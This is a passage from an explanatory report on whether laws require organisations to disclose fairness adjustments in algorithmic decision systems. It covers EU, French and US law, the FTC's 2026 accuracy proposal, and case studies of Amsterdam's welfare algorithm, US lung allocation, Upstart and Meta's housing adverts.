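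When a French agency bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, it must mention the algorithm in the letter announcing the decision. The recipient can then ask which data the agency used, which parameters it applied and, where relevant, how much weight each parameter had in their case. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Officials must be able to explain in detail how the system reached its result.

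If a French agency ran the training programme, it would probably have to publish the lottery, because the lottery is an admission rule. (French law would almost certainly bar it from selecting by ethnicity, but groups A and B could be two districts.) It is less clear whether the agency would have to publish a fairness penalty, which affects a model's numbers but is not itself a rule that officials apply. The agency would not have to disclose how much accuracy it had given up or which options it had rejected.

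### Recorded but not published

| Law | Is the fairness choice recorded? | Is its cost recorded? | Who may read the record? | When does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with metrics and tolerances if the draft standard is adopted | The decision about a trade-off, but no set measure of it | Authorities; the public gets a database entry | Before sale or use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
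| GDPR | Not specifically | No | The person concerned gets an explanation | When data is collected, and on request |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No, only the results | No | Anyone | Before use, then every year |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Steps taken against discrimination | No | Deployers, and the attorney general on request; the public would have had a summary | Never took effect |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No, but a change may require a notice | No | Deployers | From January 2027 |
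| California's privacy rules | Partly, in the risk assessment | No | The privacy agency; the person concerned can ask about parameters | From January 2027 |
| France's 2016 act | Yes, if it is a rule of the decision | No | Anyone | Already in force, for public bodies |

The AI Act and its draft standard would produce the most detailed record, but the fewest people could read it. An official could see which metric the training programme's managers chose, why they set the tolerance at 0.8 and what trade-off they accepted, while an applicant would find a short description of the system's purpose and logic. In New York, anyone could read the ratio of 0.8, but nobody would have to record how the managers reached it. France requires the rule to be published, but not the accuracy given up for it, and exempts private companies. None of these laws makes a private developer publish the tolerance it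 chose or the accuracy it gave up.

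## In the United States, is it riskier to disclose a fairness adjustment or to conceal it?

An American company that publishes its tolerance gives evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer can use. But concealing an adjustment has become risky too, because in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed treating some undisclosed adjustments as deception. Which risk is greater depends mostly on the kind of adjustment.

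### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact can arise from a neutral practice that harms one group more. The Supreme Court read the ban on disparate impact into the act in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the text in 1991.

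Suppose the training programme is an employer's apprenticeship scheme, and A and B are racial groups. Under the original rule the impact ratio is 0.625, so applicants from B could sue for disparate impact. The employer would have to show that its score bands are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it did, the applicants could win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

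The employer now adds the 28% lottery, which raises the ratio to 0.8. This weakens the case for disparate impact, but it gives the 200 people in A's lowest band a case for disparate treatment, because they had no chance of a place while people from B with the same score had a 28% chance.

### How far an employer can go

The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough to fill a vacancy immediately. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

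The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. It held that an employer may discard results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio is not enough. New Haven would have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. The Court added that before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to make it fair to people of every race.

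Congress had already banned the most direct kind of adjustment. In the 1980s, public employment offices converted scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so employers could see different percentiles for two applicants with the same raw score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful, even with good intentions, to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers both the lottery and separate cut-offs if a hiring model's score counts as a test, which is unsettled for a score based on a résumé.

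*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most use of race in university admissions. The ruling applied the Constitution and a law on organisations that receive federal money, so it does not directly govern private employers. But other laws can apply to private organisations that favour one race. In 2024, a federal appeals court used a law against racial discrimination in contracts to block a private fund's grant competition for businesses owned by Black women. A lottery open only to one racial group looks very similar to that competition.

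### Which adjustments are most exposed

The risk of a disparate treatment claim rises as group membership gets closer to the decision itself.

| Adjustment | Where group membership comes in | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Better information about everyone, such as a new entrance test for A and B | Measuring the results | Low |
| Choosing the smallest gap among equally accurate models that ignore group identity | Comparing finished models | Fairly low |
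| Reweighing the data or adding a fairness penalty | Training the model | Disputed |
| Discarding or rescoring results after people have been tested | Deciding whether the results count | High |
| Separate cut-offs, or a lottery for one group | Deciding about each person | Highest |

The closest precedent for choosing among models is probably *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). Nassau County, New York, gave more than 25,000 police applicants an exam with 25 sections, then scored only nine of the sections, partly to narrow the gap between racial groups. A federal appeals court allowed this because the county scored everyone on the same nine sections. But the county chose those sections after the applicants had taken the exam, and the ruling came ten years before *Ricci*, so a developer should not rely on it too heavily.

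A fairness penalty is harder to classify, because a model can ignore group membership and still learn to favour a group. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley demonstrated this in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018) with invented hiring data. Experience mattered for hiring, hair length did not, and women had less experience and longer hair than men. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap between men and women without using applicants' sex as an input rewarded long hair. This helped some long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women.

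A court could treat that model as neutral, because it applies one formula to everyone, or as sex discrimination by proxy. In the Harvard opinion, the Supreme Court warned that institutions cannot do indirectly what they may not do directly. Yet in 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school that had adopted race-neutral admission rules while seeking a more diverse student body.

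Scholars also disagree about which fairness adjustments are legal. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned that many fairness methods resemble affirmative action and could violate the Constitution. They suggested basing adjustments on measured past discrimination. Jason Bent, however, concluded in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that the law allowed some race-aware design. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objected to treating every such method as affirmative action. She argued that collecting better data about one group or dropping a misleading feature does not discriminate against others and needs no special justification. Kim's argument probably holds up best now, because it depends least on the affirmative action cases that the Harvard ruling undercut.

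They also disagree about when developers can correct for bias. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that *Ricci* makes it risky to correct a system's results after the fact, so developers should build fairness in from the start. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that an employer can still audit a model, find a bias and fix it for future applicants, who are not entitled to be scored by the old version. Both positions allow a developer to change next year's model, but neither offers much support for rescoring this year's applicants.

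A separate cut-off for each group is the adjustment most likely to be illegal, even though applicants can easily understand it and see exactly who benefits. A penalty applied during training is legally safer but much harder to explain.

### What a notice gives each side

Intent is often the hardest part of a disparate treatment case to prove. The training programme's sample notice would nearly prove it, because it tells applicants from group A that they cannot enter the draw even though their estimated chances are the same.

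The version for experts would also help applicants from B, because it lists the more accurate entrance test among the rejected options. If the employer dropped the lottery to avoid a claim by applicants from A, applicants from B could cite the test as a less discriminatory alternative that the employer had refused to adopt.

Giving the test only to B would be different treatment. Under the earlier assumptions, giving it to both groups would produce an impact ratio of 0.75 and an accuracy of about 76%. The employer would miss its target of 0.8, but it would treat everyone the same way and make fewer mistakes than before. An employer with an option like this would struggle to defend either the lottery or the original rule.

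Keeping the notice secret would not make the lottery lawful. If a lawsuit reaches discovery, each side can demand the other's internal documents, and the code would show that the draw was restricted to B. Federal contractors face a further risk because, since 2025, the government has required many of them to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and a false certificate can lead to triple damages. Whistleblowers can receive a share of the money, so an employee who knows about a secret lottery has a financial reason to report it.

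### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Applicants from B can expect less help from the federal government than before. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, are unconstitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the guidelines made employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race.

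According to the opinion, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and must also identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller gap. This standard is much easier on employers than the wording of the 1991 act, which requires a practice to be consistent with "business necessity" and makes the alternative a second way for the plaintiff to win rather than an extra requirement. The training programme's original rule would almost certainly count as useful under the opinion, but the entrance test would still be a problem for the employer because it is more accurate and narrows the gap.

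By custom, opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel bind federal agencies, so the EEOC must follow the opinion. But these opinions do not bind courts and cannot repeal a statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue, and the judge will decide what Title VII means. States can also enforce their own discrimination laws.

Private lawsuits are proceeding against developers as well as employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had been turned down for more than 100 jobs sued Workday, whose screening software the employers used. A federal court in California let his disparate impact claims proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim.

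The opinion also makes 0.8 an awkward target to publish, because the federal government could now cite it as evidence that a company was adjusting its hiring by race. Previously, a company might have cited this four-fifths benchmark as evidence of careful compliance.

Lending regulation has moved in the same direction. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, which makes separate cut-offs very hard to defend. For decades regulators also applied a disparate impact test, called the effects test, under the act. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was still telling some credit card lenders to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. That November it proposed removing the effects test from its rules. By then another federal regulator had told its bank examiners to stop looking for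 disparate impact.

Even without the test in the Bureau's rules, some lenders still risk disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims. States can act too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including one that its automated lending model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. A national lender therefore still has reason to measure gaps between groups, though a federal examiner is less likely to ask about them.

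### The FTC's case against silence

The opposite risk comes from an old law against unfair or deceptive business practices, section 5 of the FTC Act. On 1 July 2026 the agency released the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which an executive order had told it to write. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate output that serves the user's goals, as far as the technology allows.
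2. Customers reasonably believe this, and do not expect a hidden ideological aim.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards an aim that users neither chose nor expect is therefore likely to deceive them.
4. The reason for the steering is no defence, even if the company was trying to comply with a state law.
5. The company may avoid deceiving anyone by saying truthfully that its system puts another aim ahead of the one users expect.
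6. If a state law required a company to deceive people, it would conflict with the FTC Act, and federal law would override it.

The third step requires a deliberate choice, and a fairness penalty is deliberate by definition. The FTC does not count ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's invented facts, as steering, though a company could still deceive people about how often those errors happen.

The fifth step sets a demanding standard. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, it might not be enough to bury a line in the terms of service, or to give a single notice if later marketing implied that the system simply looks for the best answer. The disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further an aim departs from what people expect.

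Colorado's law on automated decisions is the main example for the fourth and sixth steps. In the FTC's view, a developer that could be liable for its customers' discrimination might quietly adjust its system to produce more equal results. But the fifth step weakens the sixth, because a company that can satisfy the FTC by disclosing an adjustment can obey both state and federal law, unless the state forbids the disclosure. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could reply that state laws still interfere with federal policy by making undisclosed adjustments more likely.

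The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC document as a proposal. Even a final version would not create a new offence or cancel a state law. The agency would have to prove in each case that a practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

The second step has the least evidence behind it. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the statement cites no survey or complaints to show what consumers expect. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) adds that the statement identifies nobody whom a company deceived by complying with a civil rights or AI law, and that polls show widespread distrust of AI. These are strong objections to a general theory about AI,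 but they would matter less in a case against a company that had made a specific false claim.

### When the user and the subject are different people

The FTC's argument applies best to chatbots, because the person who asks the question also reads the answer. With a hiring system, the employer is the user and the applicant is the person it evaluates, and they may want different things.

The proposal seems to cover both customers and other people, such as employees, on whom a company uses the system. Arnold & Porter report that a disclosure has to change the expectations of both groups. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, notes that the FTC has long counted businesses and workers as consumers.

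The simplest case is a developer that misleads the employer. Suppose it advertises the training programme's model as 74.0% accurate but ships it with the lottery switched on, which lowers accuracy to 71.2%. The employer has bought a less accurate model than the developer advertised. The FTC can pursue this under existing policy. It has already acted against companies over claims about the accuracy of an AI-text detector and the performance of facial recognition software. The three digital rights groups support such cases, and the ACLU once asked the agency to investigate a consulting firm's marketing of its hiring tests.

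An employer that asked for the lottery has no grounds to complain about it, but the applicants might. If the employer promises on its careers page to choose "on merit alone", the lottery contradicts that claim. If the employer doesn't explain there how it chooses, the FTC would have to rely on what applicants generally expect.

Civil rights groups describe those expectations differently. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that reasonable people expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate, so an adjustment that prevents discrimination cannot deceive them. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. It adds that using a biased system may itself be an unfair practice under section 5, as the FTC seemed to accept in 2023 when it acted against the pharmacy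 chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

This is a good defence of choosing a less biased model, but not of the lottery. Applicants from A also expect that their race will not decide whether they get a place, so a secret rule that excludes them could be deceptive by EPIC's own account of what people expect.

The FTC also cannot use Section 5 against banks, and it generally has no power over government agencies or genuine charities. A bank could therefore conceal a fairness penalty without risking FTC action, but a nonbank online lender would run that risk. The software company that sold the bank its model would still be subject to Section 5.

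### What counts as accurate?

Under the proposal, a fairness adjustment can be deceptive only if it makes a system less accurate than people expect, and critics say the FTC has not explained what accuracy means. The three digital rights groups think the concept is clear for a medical classifier that doctors can check against known diagnoses, less clear for a system that judges job applications, and incoherent for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole.

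Decision systems are in the middle. The training programme can check its predictions against its completion records, but the records themselves may be biased.

The National Consumer Law Center takes the opposite view to the FTC. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the center's director of racial justice advocacy says that testing systems and removing bias makes them more accurate, which is true of only some adjustments.

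The Lawyers' Committee asks whether it would be deceptive to fix a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants. If the two groups are equally likely to pay their rent, the fix removes an error and serves a landlord who wants reliable tenants. But the example leaves out the hard case, in which the groups' payment records differ and the developer narrows the gap in approval rates anyway. The landlord would want to know about that adjustment, whether or not the developer was right to make it.

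A developer can avoid much of this argument by stating the measure it used. Others can check a claim such as "correct for 71.2% of past applicants, judged by our completion records." Calling the system "accurate and unbiased" leaves the FTC and civil rights groups to supply their own definitions.

### Is a required disclosure compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, says that the FTC's option for companies to avoid liability by admitting their ideological biases is compelled speech. The three digital rights groups agree and compare it to forcing someone to profess a belief, because a company would have to say it had put ideology ahead of accuracy even if it thought it had made its system more accurate.

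An exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court ruling about lawyers' advertisements, which generally allows the government to require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. The joint comment suggests that some AI disclosures might qualify, including summaries of technical facts about a model, the written instructions a company gives its chatbot, and standard test results once those are reliable enough.

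The exception would probably cover a statement that the training programme admits 28% of B's lowest band, or that its impact ratio is 0.8, but not a confession that the programme had sacrificed merit for equality. The reasons for choosing 0.8 are a less clear case because they are partly opinion. The joint comment quotes two legal writers who think that transparency laws are harder to defend when they demand interpretive judgments, such as assessments of possible bias. A law that required companies to publish only numbers would therefore be easier to defend than one that made them justify their idea of fairness. Even requiring numbers carries some risk, since a court could decide that anything about race and hiring is controversial.

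The objection is also weaker for decision systems than for chatbots. The ACLU compares a chatbot developer's choices to a newspaper's editorial decisions, but says that using AI to choose whom to hire or house is conduct, which the government can regulate. It does not think New York City's audit law raises First Amendment concerns. The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

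Some of the FTC's critics share its dislike of state AI laws. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree that a patchwork of state rules burdens companies and want Congress to replace it with a national framework. But they oppose what they call "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees free-speech problems in state laws and also urges the FTC to show restraint.

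### Trying to comply with everything

A developer that sells hiring software nationwide faces conflicting demands. Some states and applicants from group B want it to reduce gaps between the groups that it cannot justify. Applicants from group A can sue if it does so by treating them differently. The FTC may object if the developer discloses too little.

Concealing an adjustment that applies the same rule to everyone is usually riskier than disclosing it. Disclosure reveals no difference in treatment, and concealment could make the product's accuracy claims misleading. Disclosing a separate cut-off or a lottery based on race or sex makes a lawsuit more likely. But hiding such a rule doesn't make it lawful and could add a charge of deception, so the developer should replace the rule. The legality of a fairness penalty is unsettled, so a company that uses one must either publish a method that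 may be unlawful or conceal it and risk being asked about it.

A cautious developer would make its adjustment before the system scored any real applicants. It would treat a low impact ratio as a reason to search for a better model, instead of promising to reach a fixed ratio whatever the cost. It might then put this notice on its sales page, and ask employers to show it to applicants:

> We trained 60 versions of this model and tested them on past applicants. Five were within half a percentage point of the most accurate. We chose the one of those five with the smallest difference in selection rates between groups. The model does not use race or sex, and it scores everyone the same way.

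This is more specific than saying the system complies with discrimination law, which Arnold & Porter doubt would clearly satisfy the FTC. The developer would also have to stop advertising the model as the most accurate available. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends checking public claims about accuracy against what the model optimises and documenting any competing objectives. Those documents could help the developer show that it acted carefully, but its opponents in a lawsuit could also read them.

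The notice would not protect the developer completely. An applicant from A could argue that the developer chose the model because of race, and would find some support in the Harvard opinion. An applicant from B could ask why the developer stopped at 60 versions, or why it would not give up a whole percentage point of accuracy. No federal agency has promised that a notice like this is enough.

Never adjusting the model may look safer, because it gives applicants from A no obvious claim. The developer can still face disparate impact suits from private plaintiffs and states, but the main federal employment regulator is unlikely to bring one. The Lawyers' Committee fears that the FTC's proposal will make companies afraid to comply with civil rights law and so push them to leave their models unadjusted. That would be a perverse result for a policy about accuracy, because a developer that stops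 looking for less discriminatory models may also miss a more accurate one.

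## What happened where such choices were published?

There are few precedents for publishing a fairness setting. Four systems come close: a check on welfare applications in Amsterdam, the score that ranks Americans waiting for a lung transplant, the credit model of the online lender Upstart, and Meta's delivery of housing adverts. In all four, outsiders could read at least part of what people had tuned and what happened afterwards.

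### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, which did not include sex or ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit their home. City officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases they investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

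They first had to decide what avoiding bias meant. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by a newsroom that has examined such systems in five European countries, they chose to equalise the false positive share. This is the number of people the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. A needless investigation harms the person who goes through it, and the officials wanted to spread that harm evenly. The original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality like this:

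| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of applicants the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 29% more often than Dutch applicants, by the city's metric. Among people who needed no investigation, it flagged non-Dutch applicants 70% more often. But when the model flagged someone, it was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

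The figures diverge because the base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When a group has fewer blameless members, the model can wrongly flag fewer people, which lowers the group's false positive share. If the city had equalised its metric on these data, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 30% more likely to face an investigation than a blameless Dutch one.

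The labels add to the problem because they came from past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling was subjective. If a caseworker had wrongly marked a non-Dutch applicant as suspect, the metric would count a flag on that person as correct.

The city tested its original model on applications from 2021 and 2022, which experts reinvestigated without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To narrow this gap, the city reweighted its training data. It gave past cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the opposite for the other cases. After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

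Other groups did not benefit. The city did not try to correct gaps by sex, age or parenthood. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the adjusted model widened that gap. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and investigators found problems about as often as before. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving Smart Check.

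The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for real applications, which would explain part of this failure. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The City of Amsterdam had first given the public a more optimistic account. Its entry in the Dutch algorithm register said that on almost all sensitive characteristics the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now", and that the model judged applications better than staff did. The city wrote the entry before the pilot had finished, and the pilot supported neither claim.

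Lighthouse Reports obtained much more. When it asked for documents in early 2023, the city promptly handed over its code and technical records. Other governments had resisted releasing similar material for over a year. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them the totals for eight demographic splits at three stages, before and after the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports published its findings in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The Pulitzer Center supported the project.

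Those articles appeared more than a year after the city had stopped, so they did not cause the decision. Other cities could learn from them, but not from the register entry, that a model can pass its fairness tests after an adjustment and then fail them in use.

### Points for a lung

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a national network, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, decides who gets the first offer. Since 2023 it has ranked candidates by a single score out of 100. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the weights before and after a vote by the network's board in November 2025:

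| What earns points | From 2023 | After the 2025 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Outcome: expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology: blood type, height and immune sensitivities that make a compatible donor harder to find | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access: being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25% | 23.6% |
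| Placement efficiency: distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10% | 15% |

The points for biology are the clearest example of a hand-tuned fairness parameter. A short person needs small lungs and may wait longer than a tall person who is just as ill. The extra points offset part of that disadvantage, and people had to choose how much of it to offset.

The network did this in several stages. Valapour and colleagues describe multiple rounds of revealed preference analysis, a method that infers how much people value each goal from the choices they make. These rounds led to weights of 15% for biology and 20% for access, and the network's lung committee then asked for further analysis. The New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium, which represents patients and professionals, says in a comment on HRSA's page that the work took two years, involved nearly 200 clinicians,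 patients and administrators, and included modelling with researchers at MIT. According to the consortium, the simulations showed that a small weight on placement efficiency reduced deaths among the sickest people on the waiting list, which is why the committee chose a weight of 10%.

The network also consulted the public before it decided. Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* presented the proposed weights for comment and described their likely effects on particular groups of patients. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in a document of the same title, then briefed the board on the weights and the public's response.

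Measurement continued after the launch. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) reported results for the separate attributes in the score, including medical urgency. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, concludes that the score appears to have improved access for short candidates, women and some patients whose immune systems reject many donors. People with blood group O, people with the most severe immune sensitivities and patients at hospitals that turn down more organs still fare worse. Lungs also travel further than before.

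The review and HRSA both point to another problem: more lungs now go out of sequence, bypassing candidates with higher scores. In October 2025 HRSA reported that this rise correlated with the introduction of the score. On 20 November the network's board responded with an emergency vote to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and shrink every other weight in proportion.

Five points may sound minor, but the weights work as exchange rates, much like λ in a fairness penalty. Under the 2023 weights, the whole distance scale was worth 40% as much as the whole urgency scale. It is now worth 64% as much. Suppose two candidates differ only in urgency and distance. One is sicker and earns 60% of the urgency points but only 30% of the distance points. The other is nearer, and earns 35% and 90%. Under the 2023 weights the sicker candidate leads by a quarter of a point. Under the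 new weights the nearer one leads by about three points. (The board also changed how distance converts into points, which this example ignores.)

Patient groups objected. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other organisations asked HRSA and the network in writing for clarification. Many of the July commenters were transplant recipients or relatives, with far more at stake than the participants in experiments on invented systems. Several wrote that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and that early modelling suggested it would increase deaths among high-risk patients. The New York consortium said nobody had published modelling to support the 15% weight, or data showing that the old weights had caused the rise in out-of-sequence transplants.

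The consortium is right that a correlation with the score's introduction does not show that a 10% weight on distance was too low, and HRSA itself expects that the change will not completely solve the problem. But if hospitals and organ agencies often bypass the ranking, the published weights no longer describe who receives lungs, and keeping the weights unchanged would not fix that.

Because the weights are public, readers can also check critics' claims. One commenter wrongly believed that the board had abolished the score. Others wrote that the board had taken five points from categories describing a patient's medical condition, but about 1.4 of the five came from the points for children and past donors. Publication did not, however, give patients a say before the decision. The new weights were already in force when HRSA collected the July comments.

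### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, were concerned that lending criteria based on education could harm communities of colour. Upstart agreed with them to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax said its task included finding out whether Upstart could adopt less discriminatory alternatives that kept the model accurate. It published its first report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in 2021 and three more by March 2024.

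Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) reports that the monitor found no gaps in pricing and no evidence that the variables in Upstart's model acted as close proxies for protected groups. The monitor did find that Upstart approved Black applicants less often. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores".

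Relman Colfax (2024) also believed it had found an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have reduced the gap for Black applicants. But it explains that Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor could no longer recommend that alternative, so it recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current model and future updates.

The two sides then disagreed about how accurate an alternative has to be. Under disparate impact law, the test is whether it would reasonably meet the lender's legitimate business needs. Relman Colfax wanted the comparison to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. In its final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, Relman Colfax called the issue "critical" and warned against assuming that an alternative is viable only if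 it performs exactly as well as the original.

The training programme illustrates the monitor's concern. Suppose its managers compare their original model with an alternative on 2,000 past applicants. The models disagree about 200 people, and the original is right about 105 of them and the alternative about 95. Measured accuracy is 74.0% for the original and 73.5% for the alternative. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching to the alternative runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.9, so the managers cannot tell from this test which model is more accurate. A rule requiring at least equal measured accuracy would still reject the alternative. It would also reject, by chance, nearly half of all alternatives that were truly just as accurate as the original.

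Upstart's concern is also reasonable, since the same interval is consistent with a true loss of almost two points, and lenders pay for their models' mistakes. More data would narrow the interval but might not end the argument. With 200,000 applicants and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.6 points. Everyone could then agree that the alternative was slightly less accurate and still disagree about whether the smaller gap was worth it. Someone has to set a tolerance for lost accuracy as well as for the gap between groups.

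Upstart and its monitor had not agreed on an alternative model when the monitorship ended. According to a joint statement on Upstart's website, the company adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its alternative model, saying that it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gaps. The monitor did not validate those claims, so readers of the statement can learn what the disagreement was about but have no independent evidence on whether Upstart's version worked.

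### Meta's housing adverts

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* records that Meta's case began in August 2018, when a federal housing official filed a complaint about how Facebook targeted and delivered housing adverts. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, and Meta settled within a week. It paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, the bid adjustment that Imana and colleagues later tested.

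In January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, and the Justice Department announced the main ones. The targets tightened in stages during the year. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers January to April, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers September to December. For adverts with more than 1,000 showings, the outside reviewer reported these shares of adverts within each limit:

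| Largest gap allowed | Early 2023: target | Early 2023: result | Late 2023: target | Late 2023: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| 5% by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| 10% by estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| 5% by estimated race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met every target in both periods, and the results improved, but its margin on the 10% limit by race shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3. Meta may have tuned the system only enough to pass the test, or the later target may have been close to the best the system could do.

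The paired adverts that Imana and colleagues bought help to show how large the gaps would have been without the system, which the results above do not. Without the adjustment, the racial gap exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the gap was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15, although the researchers' way of estimating the eligible audience favours that result. The gap between men and women was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the adjustment, so the system had little to correct for those adverts.

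Guidehouse's reports also show how much a published target depends on the measurement method. Meta estimates users' race and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race. When Guidehouse tested this on invented adverts, 54.2% had a racial gap of 5% or less without the noise, but only 32.9% did with it. Meta's tests also found that noise tends to make gaps look larger, so the official results may understate how many adverts were within the limits. A company that measured without noise could meet the same target with larger real gaps.

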